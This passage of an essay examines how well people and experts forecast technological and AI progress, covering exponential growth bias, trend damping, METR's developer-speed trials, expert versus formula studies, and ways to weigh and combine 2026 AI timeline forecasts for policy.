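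With four years left, the slow scenario for 2030 already looks too slow in some fields. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in mathematics it already does so often. The scenario also has AI completing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, while METR's 50% horizon on tidier software tasks is now several times longer. But it also includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and household robots are still mostly at the demonstration stage.

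## Studies of how people judge progress and extend trends

Forecasters in the AI tournaments often knew the measured trend and predicted that it would slow. Psychologists have studied this habit and related ones in experiments with known answers. Some test how well people extend a trend, and others how well they sense speed. Most participants were students, programmers or members of the public, so leading scientists may have learned to avoid some of their errors.

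### Exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. In one such series, an index rises from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and would reach 22,026 five years later if the growth continued.

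The correct method multiplies the last number by *e*^*b* each year, where *b* is the growth rate (1 in this series). Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), explain that people behaved as if they were multiplying by

*α* × *e*^(*βb*).

Here *α* is a general willingness to give large numbers, and *β* is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. Usually *α* was 1 or slightly more. For most people, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If *α* is 1, these values of *β* give predictions of about 400 and 180 for the index above.

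An error of this kind has a large effect on forecast dates. Someone who perceives only a fifth of the growth rate expects a wait five times too long. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,000-fold in about ten years, but that person would expect it to take fifty.

People also underestimate the total growth that ordinary rates produce over time. In a 2009 study, Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year (Mother Jones, 2009). The correct answer is 239%, but about nine in ten people guessed too low, and only 10–15% answered between half and double the true figure. Experts underestimated by less, according to Econlib (2009).

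The size of the error depends on how the information is presented. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele described an epidemic that started with about 1,000 cases and asked how many there would be after 30 days. They gave some people the daily growth rate and others the doubling time, and 111 to 116 people answered each version.

| Description of the growth | Share who underestimated | Median answer | Correct answer |
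|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

The median answer for fast growth was 17 times higher when people knew the doubling time, though it was still only about a quarter of the correct figure. Giving a doubling time for its time horizon, as METR does, should therefore help readers somewhat. A logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase has the same height, also helps. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler and colleagues showed 122 people 20 graphs each during the Covid-19 epidemic. The participants' predictions were close to the target on logarithmic scales and much too low on ordinary ones.

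People do even better when a quantity shrinks. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht exponential series that fell towards zero. Among those who predicted a future value, the median student accounted for 54–65% of the growth rate, and the best quarter answered correctly. Others estimated when a series would reach a given level, a task much closer to forecasting when a technology will arrive. The correct year was always 1980, and about three quarters of their answers were no later than 1982. A researcher who follows a falling error rate or price might therefore judge dates better than one who follows a rising score.

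More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), gave 128 students at Leiden three, five or seven numbers covering the same rise. Students who saw three numbers made predictions about three times as high as students who saw seven did, which was closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. If scientists do the same, someone who reads every new paper in a field could underestimate its growth more than someone who looks once a year, but Wagenaar and Timmers did not test this.

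People are also poor judges of their own accuracy at this task. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants greatly overestimated how accurate they had been, even though Cordes, Foltice and Langer offered rewards for good answers.

### Trend damping

Trend damping is the habit of extending a trend less steeply than the data. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) asked 350 MBA students to forecast from 18 series and compared their forecasts with straight lines fitted by regression. The forecasts were too low for rising series and too high for falling ones.

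Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested whether people continue trends too gently because they start from the last point and don't adjust far enough. They showed people charts of 50 past values and asked them to mark the next eight. In one experiment, they analysed answers from 243 British participants, who each saw straight lines of five different slopes. The participants continued the steepest lines too gently and the shallowest too steeply. If they had only failed to adjust far enough, they would have continued every line too gently. They also continued the same line more steeply if the other lines they had seen were steep.

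Harvey and Reimers ran another version of the experiment, in which each person saw a single chart, to test whether participants had only been drifting towards the average of the charts they were shown. In the 965 sets of answers analysed, people still damped straight and accelerating trends and continued a slowing trend too steeply. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people compare a trend with the ones they have met in life and expect it to behave more like those.

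An earlier study by Gideon Keren supports this conclusion. He showed people in Canada and Israel tables of food prices that rose exponentially and asked them to predict later prices. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, were closer. Scientists' experience may matter in the same way, so someone who spent twenty years in a slow field could struggle to extrapolate from sudden fast progress, even with the figures in front of them.

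In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. Harvey and Reimers found more of a problem with straight lines, but the two studies could both be right if errors on steep and shallow lines partly cancel. Both teams found that people underestimate accelerating growth, which is what forecasters of AI usually have to extend.

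### Why damping can be sensible

The experimenters drew their charts from fixed formulas, but real trends often weaken. Animal populations, tumours and sales of new technologies tend to grow quickly at first, slow as they run short of resources or customers, and then level off. Early on, this kind of growth is indistinguishable from exponential growth. Someone who expects a steep trend to weaken is therefore using information that the chart leaves out.

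Statistical forecasts also improve with damping. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) used 1,001 real series to test a model that gradually flattens uncertain trends. It was more accurate than models that extended the trend in a straight line, especially when forecasting far into the future. Harvey and Reimers report that a later test on 3,003 series confirmed the result. They also point out that both people and the best statistical models damp noisy series more.

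These tests show that damping works on average, but it can still cause large errors for a forecaster who works on one technology. Damping would have helped with fusion's triple product, but it hurt Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Designers of statistical models also test how much to damp, while people judge the amount by intuition. The prediction of 15,000 cases instead of a million was far too low to be prudent.

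Damping and exponential growth bias both lead people to predict that a growing technology will advance later than it does, so they cannot explain why Simon, Minsky and Bhabha predicted advances too early. People in the experiments saw accurate data and knew what level they were being asked about, whereas the founders of AI did not know how far away their goal was.

### Programmers who felt faster

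In early 2025 METR tested whether people can sense their own speed. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks from their projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. Economists forecast a reduction of 39%, and machine-learning researchers forecast 38%.

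The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 but felt like 80. Even at the low end of the confidence interval, AI slowed them down, so they had the direction wrong. These were skilled people judging familiar work they had just finished, which ought to be far easier than judging how fast a science is advancing.

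METR ran a second trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR believes AI probably was speeding programmers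 up by early 2026, so the first trial is not good evidence about current tools.

The programmers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help more, even though their estimates of how much it helped were poor. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected a large saving, compared with 6% overall.

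Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster, but median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR thinks people fill the time they save with less important tasks, such as building an elaborate display for data that didn't need one. Respondents also recalled that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. This is a reason to treat such estimates with caution, although the two results don't contradict each other, because the groups had different jobs and METR measured different things.

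METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that this is because they knew about the first trial and corrected for it. That would suggest that feedback can improve people's sense of speed, but the staff may also do different work or have overcorrected.

The trials concern a person's own work, not the progress of a whole field. A researcher judging a field can compare published results from many groups, which a programmer can't do for an afternoon's work. But the researcher never sees how the field would have moved without a new tool or idea. The trials are most directly useful for judging forecasts that rely on employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, as Kokotajlo's forecast of an Automated Coder partly did.

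### Expert judgement against simple rules

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s. In a typical study, a clinician reads a patient's file and predicts, for example, whether the patient will recover, while a formula makes the same prediction by combining facts from the file using fixed weights. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6–16%. The remaining studies found little difference.

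The experts' experience made no clear difference, and they did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. Interviews give vivid impressions, which people tend to weight too heavily. A flawless ride in a driverless car or an impressive chatbot demonstration may affect a researcher similarly.

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so someone who knows about the accident will predict better. The fusion budget cuts of 1995 were the same kind of exception for anyone extending the trend in the triple product. Meehl worried that experts see too many such exceptions and overrule the formula too often.

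A formula of this kind needs many past cases with known outcomes, such as the thousands of patients a hospital has treated. Grove and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for using a rule on repeated questions, such as next year's cost of solar panels, and weaker evidence about a unique event, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts, published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, is closer to technology forecasting. From the 1980s onwards, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who were paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers. One, as paraphrased by Open Philanthropy, was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

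Someone who knows nothing about a question with three possible answers can give each a probability of one third. The experts' probabilities were less well calibrated than these equal ones, although the experts were somewhat better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. They did little better in their own specialities than outside them.

Tetlock also tried simple rules, including one that predicted the recent trend in each country would continue. He found no area in which the experts clearly beat these rules. The best experts' forecasts accounted for about a fifth of the variation in outcomes, while more elaborate statistical models accounted for nearly half. This is the fairest comparison for forecasts based on a sense of progress, because the experts had the history used in the rules and could add anything else they knew. But political statistics usually change slowly, which suits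 a rule that predicts more of the same, and such a rule would not have predicted a new event like the first nuclear chain reaction.

Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted more often forecast worse and were more overconfident, probably because bold, confident stories make better television than heavily qualified ones. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts that newspapers choose to print, but Tetlock did not test whether researchers who had made important discoveries forecast worse than their colleagues. In the Expert Survey, citation counts made no significant difference to the dates people gave.

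People often cite the study as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Open Philanthropy checked and found that accuracy had moved towards chance over that period, but by less than the popular claim implies. Few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts for up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects. Building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, which may be why specialists could see it coming. (Superforecasters, whom Tetlock identified in later tournaments, were less accurate than specialists about AI.)

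### When intuition can be trusted

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the same signs to precede the same events, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They reached this agreement from opposing traditions. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse and got their crews out.

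| Judgement | Regular environment | Practice with quick feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A chess master choosing a move | Yes | Yes, thousands of games |
| A nurse sensing that a baby has an infection | Yes | Yes, test results within days |
| An investor picking individual shares | Barely | Frequent, but mostly noise |
| A scientist judging whether an experiment will work | Often | Usually, within weeks or months |
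| A scientist predicting when a breakthrough will come | Doubtful | Almost none |

A scientist who forecasts a breakthrough once in a career fails the condition about feedback almost by definition. Turing, Bhabha and Cockcroft all died before they could learn from the results of their forecasts. Turing died four years after making his fifty-year forecast. Bhabha died in 1966, nine years before his deadline for fusion, and Cockcroft in 1967, a year before the earliest date he had given. Karpathy got some feedback from years of watching other people's predictions, but he had seen few technologies go all the way from promising to routine.

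The environment is also irregular. Neutrons were a false sign of progress with ZETA but a true one with uranium. Chess programs and translation improved for different reasons. A researcher who had learned the signs from one of these cases could easily have misread another.

Physicists had better intuition about problems that gave them regular feedback, as Spitzer's doubts about ZETA and Rutherford's about proton beams show. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, without noticing which are which. A physicist may feel as sure of a predicted date thirty years away as of the result of next week's experiment, so a listener cannot tell from the physicist's confidence whether the judgement is a skilled one.

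## How much weight to give an expert's prediction about AI

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a long-range forecast is right, so a listener has to check what exactly the expert predicts, whether any measured trend is relevant to it, whether the expert's past forecasts have been scored, what the expert gains from being believed, and whether the reasons go beyond an impression. Leading AI researchers made several forecasts in 2026 that a listener can check in this way.

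### Checking a forecast

*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could meet the definition and fail the test, because most people have human-level cognition but could not have discovered general relativity. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 needs to know which standard he meant.

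Some statements are too vague to score. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". "High" could mean 15% or 60%, so if no takeover happens, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, but Field doesn't mention a predicted date.

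A measured trend usually bears on only part of a forecast about AI. METR's time horizon helps to predict when AI will complete long software projects, but nobody has a measured trend for the chance of an AI takeover. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, said in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are two of the fields where researchers have measured progress best, so a good question for him is why other fields will not follow.

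Few leading researchers have a record of forecasts scored against outcomes. Christiano has an unusually good record to examine, including the lost bet on driverless taxis and the 8% chance he gave to an AI winning Olympiad gold, and he thinks he has missed about equally often in both directions. Records matter because experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. According to the magazine Resources, some experts' 90% confidence ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while other experts' ranges are reliable. A record should also come from questions similar to the one the expert is now answering. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* notes that superforecasters consistently beat intelligence analysts who had classified information, but on AI benchmarks superforecasters did worse than specialists.

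Both optimists and sceptics can gain from being believed. Hassabis leads a company that sells AI. LeCun calls large language models a dead end while building a rival approach at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on either man's word, though they don't show that either is wrong or insincere. A forecast deserves a little more trust when the forecaster has something to lose by making it. Christiano staked money on his taxi forecasts, and Hinton's warning is about technology he spent his career developing.

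LeCun does give reasons that others can check. He argued in a recent interview that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives his arithmetic. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about as long as a word) of roughly three bytes each, or about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest language models get from text.

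LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion also assumes that AI needs visual data. People born blind learn to reason without it, although they have other senses. Developers train leading models on images as well as text, so LeCun could be right that text alone is not enough and still be wrong about how far away human-level AI is.

Hassabis's reasons are harder to check. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The end of his range moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months, though Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. The Chinese report gives progress at his drug-discovery company as one basis for the latest change. That company had not yet tested a drug in people, and success with drugs would be weak evidence that AI can match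 the full range of human abilities. Hassabis also said he was "updating nearer and nearer", but a forecaster who expects to keep moving a date in the same direction should make the whole change at once.

### Combining a trend with a judgement

The comparisons by Fye and colleagues and by Meng's team both suggest starting from a measured trend where one exists. A forecaster can then use an expert's judgement to adjust it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large the adjustment should be.

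Suppose a trend model gives 10 years until some event, and such models are typically wrong by a factor of 2. An expert says 20 years, and such experts are typically wrong by a factor of 4. It makes sense to work with logarithms, because a 10-year forecast is wrong by the same factor whether the event takes 5 years or 20. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each forecast by one over the square of its typical error on the log scale (its inverse variance). Since log 4 is twice log 2, the trend gets four times the expert's weight, or 80% against 20%:

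combined forecast = 10^0.8 × 20^0.2 ≈ 11.5 years.

The combined forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.9, which gives a range of 6 to 21 years. This result depends heavily on the errors the forecaster assumes.

| Typical error of the trend model | Typical error of the expert | Weight on the trend | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | 80% | 11.5 years |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 4 | 61% | 13.1 years |
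| Factor of 4 | Factor of 4 | 50% | 14.1 years |
| Factor of 4 | Factor of 2 | 20% | 17.4 years |

The expert may also have looked at the same trend. If the two errors in the original example have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the expert's forecast falls to zero, because that forecast is then equivalent to the trend forecast plus random error and adds no information. An expert who knows about something outside the data, such as a budget cut, is more useful than one who has only studied the same chart.

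Typical errors are hard to estimate. An error estimate for a trend model should allow for a badly chosen input, like the rate of algorithmic progress in Biological Anchors. Few expert forecasts of dates have been scored. Herbert Simon's chess forecast was wrong by a factor of 4 and Rémi Coulom's Go forecast by a factor of about 5, but people remember those cases partly because the errors were large.

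Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a survey about Covid-19, experts gave ranges they expected to be right 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges need to be at least 1.7 times as wide. An equally overconfident AI expert who said "10 to 40 years" should have said about 6 to 65. The experts were still more accurate than laypeople, including those who were good with numbers, so overconfidence is a reason to widen an expert's range but not to prefer a layperson's prediction.

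Interviewers can try to widen experts' ranges beforehand. One proposed hybrid method of expert elicitation alternates between specialists in a technology and people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread. Its designers reason that a technology's future cost and performance depend on more than the technology itself. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. The briefings address a real fault, since fusion physicists, for example, might have given better dates if someone had briefed them on Congress. But wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the truth more often and are still narrow enough to be useful, which can't be judged from their width alone.

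### Why agreement may add little

Ten experts who agree seem much more persuasive than one. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. A thousand such experts would still be worth only 1.25.

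In the earlier example, suppose ten experts, rather than one, say 20 years, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 4. The combined forecast rises from 11.5 years to 16.4 if their errors are independent, but only to 11.8 if the errors correlate at 0.8. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI researchers, but they read the same papers, use the same models and react to the same events. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also gave a range of two to three years, for AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks. His range ends in January 2028, before Hassabis's begins, so the two forecasts cover different dates despite the matching numbers.

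*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. Someone who relies on one expert's range would therefore miss about half the variance. The whole panel can also share an error. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in 2026.

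When two experts disagree, it helps to find a question that will be answered sooner and on which they also disagree. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, breaks scenarios for the next five years into things that people can measure soon. A crowd of forecasters predicts each measure, and the researchers compare the predictions with past trends. *Wisdom of the crowd as arbiter of expert disagreement* (Page, 2021) uses the same forecasting platform to break a dispute among experts about the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley into smaller questions. Hassabis and LeCun could similarly each predict what robots will be able to do in an unfamiliar kitchen by the end of 2027. One of them would probably have to revise his view of physical skills after seeing the result, though it would not settle when AGI will arrive.

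### Whom to defer to

Armstrong and colleagues would give experts' dates little weight. They draw on research showing that experts judge well when the thing they judge stays the same, the task repeats, they get feedback and the problem can be broken into parts. Predicting when AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions, and it also fails Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking the problem up, or asking experts to design a simple model and using that model instead of their judgement.

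They also suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If Europe had had less coal, for example, the Industrial Revolution would have been delayed, so a model that forecasts AI from the spacing of past economic revolutions depends on historical accidents. Moore's law would have survived most such changes. Applied to fusion in 1995, the test would have shown that the trend in the triple product depended on governments paying for ever larger machines.

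Case studies by Armstrong and colleagues show the limits of picking experts by their qualifications. In 1965, any reasonable criterion would have favoured the founders of AI over Dreyfus, who had no training in the field, yet he was more accurate about the next decade. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that when experts strongly disagree, it is usually impossible to tell who is right, so everyone should be less certain. That advice applies equally to people who predict AI will arrive late and people who predict it will arrive early.

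Robin Hanson prefers to forecast from long-run rates of progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and argued that innovation mostly consists of many small steps. If human-level AI had an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 200 years or so, its chance of arriving next year would be about 0.5%, which might justify preparing now. But if the field has taken decades to get halfway in small steps, it is very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five years.

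Hanson added that past experience is a guide only if researchers are still working on similar problems with similar tools. That is probably no longer the case, because effective compute has grown and single models now do a wide range of work. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there. Hassabis now thinks roughly that, and though he may be wrong, Hanson can no longer cite agreement among veterans. Hanson's rule still makes sense where methods and progress have changed less, which may include some kinds of robotics.

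Christiano learned from losing bets to respect what specialists know about obstacles, even when they cannot easily explain it. In 2023, however, he noticed that AI specialists were more optimistic than he was, unlike specialists in driverless cars. He estimated a 30% chance that AI would be able to cheaply replace any human expert by 2033, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low.

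Knowledge of obstacles is most useful while a field keeps using the same methods. Coulom's knowledge of Go and Rutherford's knowledge of proton beams became much less useful once someone found another method. Someone weighing a prediction can therefore ask specialists whether a different method would face the same obstacle.

Researchers closest to the work sometimes see changes before any measure records them, as people who defer to the leading AI companies argue. Fermi and Szilard knew about the neutrons from uranium before almost anyone else, and AI companies test models months before releasing them. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The mathematics result suggests that the panel was too cautious on at least one question.

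But being close to the work can also mislead experts, as it did the ZETA team and the programmers in METR's first trial. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites an analysis of German and Austrian surveys in which the experts who rated their own knowledge highest were more optimistic than those who rated theirs slightly lower. A good compromise is to trust insiders more about what they have observed than about what they predict from it for a distant date. If an insider says an unreleased model can run a month-long project, others can check that claim within months.

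### Whether eminence should count

Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio, so the award gives no reason to prefer either man's view of the danger from AI. Hinton now warns that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, while LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

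Eminence is good evidence that a researcher understands how current systems work and can recognise an important result, so it is a reason to read their argument carefully. But neither the Expert Survey nor Tetlock's study of political experts provides any evidence that eminence improves forecasts. High status may even make experts overconfident, because they and everyone else expect them to be right, according to *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*. In that study, specialists on New Zealand's bays gave wider ranges after a workshop with their peers than before.

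Armstrong and colleagues warn of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is excellent in one way is excellent in others. When someone makes a forecast outside their field, they suggest imagining that it came from someone quite different, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, and seeing whether it becomes less convincing. The test is also useful for famous AI researchers, but it has to allow for evidence that only insiders can see. LeCun's data arithmetic would be just as good if it came from the archbishop, but a report of what an unreleased model can do would not be, because the archbishop could not have seen the model.

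### Acting when the date could be early or late

A government cannot wait until experts agree, and it should not plan only for the middle date. In the first example above, the combined forecast was 11.5 years. If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the event has about a 9% chance of coming within five years and a 10% chance of taking more than 25. Suppose putting off a precaution for five years saves money but leaves the country unprepared if AI arrives in that time. With a 9% chance of that, waiting is worthwhile only if being unprepared would cost less than about eleven times the money saved.

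Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Hanson argued in 2019 that people would later know more about AI's problems and have more resources to deal with them. He also worried that false alarms would make people ignore later warnings. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, so few people will listen when it really is. Hassabis makes the related point that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". These are good arguments against large commitments that depend on one date, such as closing medical schools' radiology programmes in 2016. They are weaker against cheap measures that are easy to reverse, or against stating a risk as a probability, which is not a false alarm just because the event does not happen.

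Hanson's most practical suggestion was that researchers list the problems AI still cannot handle and keep checking them, so that people would know when to act. Sceptics and optimists could both accept this plan, because it commits governments to strong measures only if AI reaches an agreed level. But the warning has to come early enough. METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. If that continues and a government needs 18 months to respond, the horizon will grow 32-fold between the warning and the response. Governments would therefore have to set the trigger far below the level that worries them.
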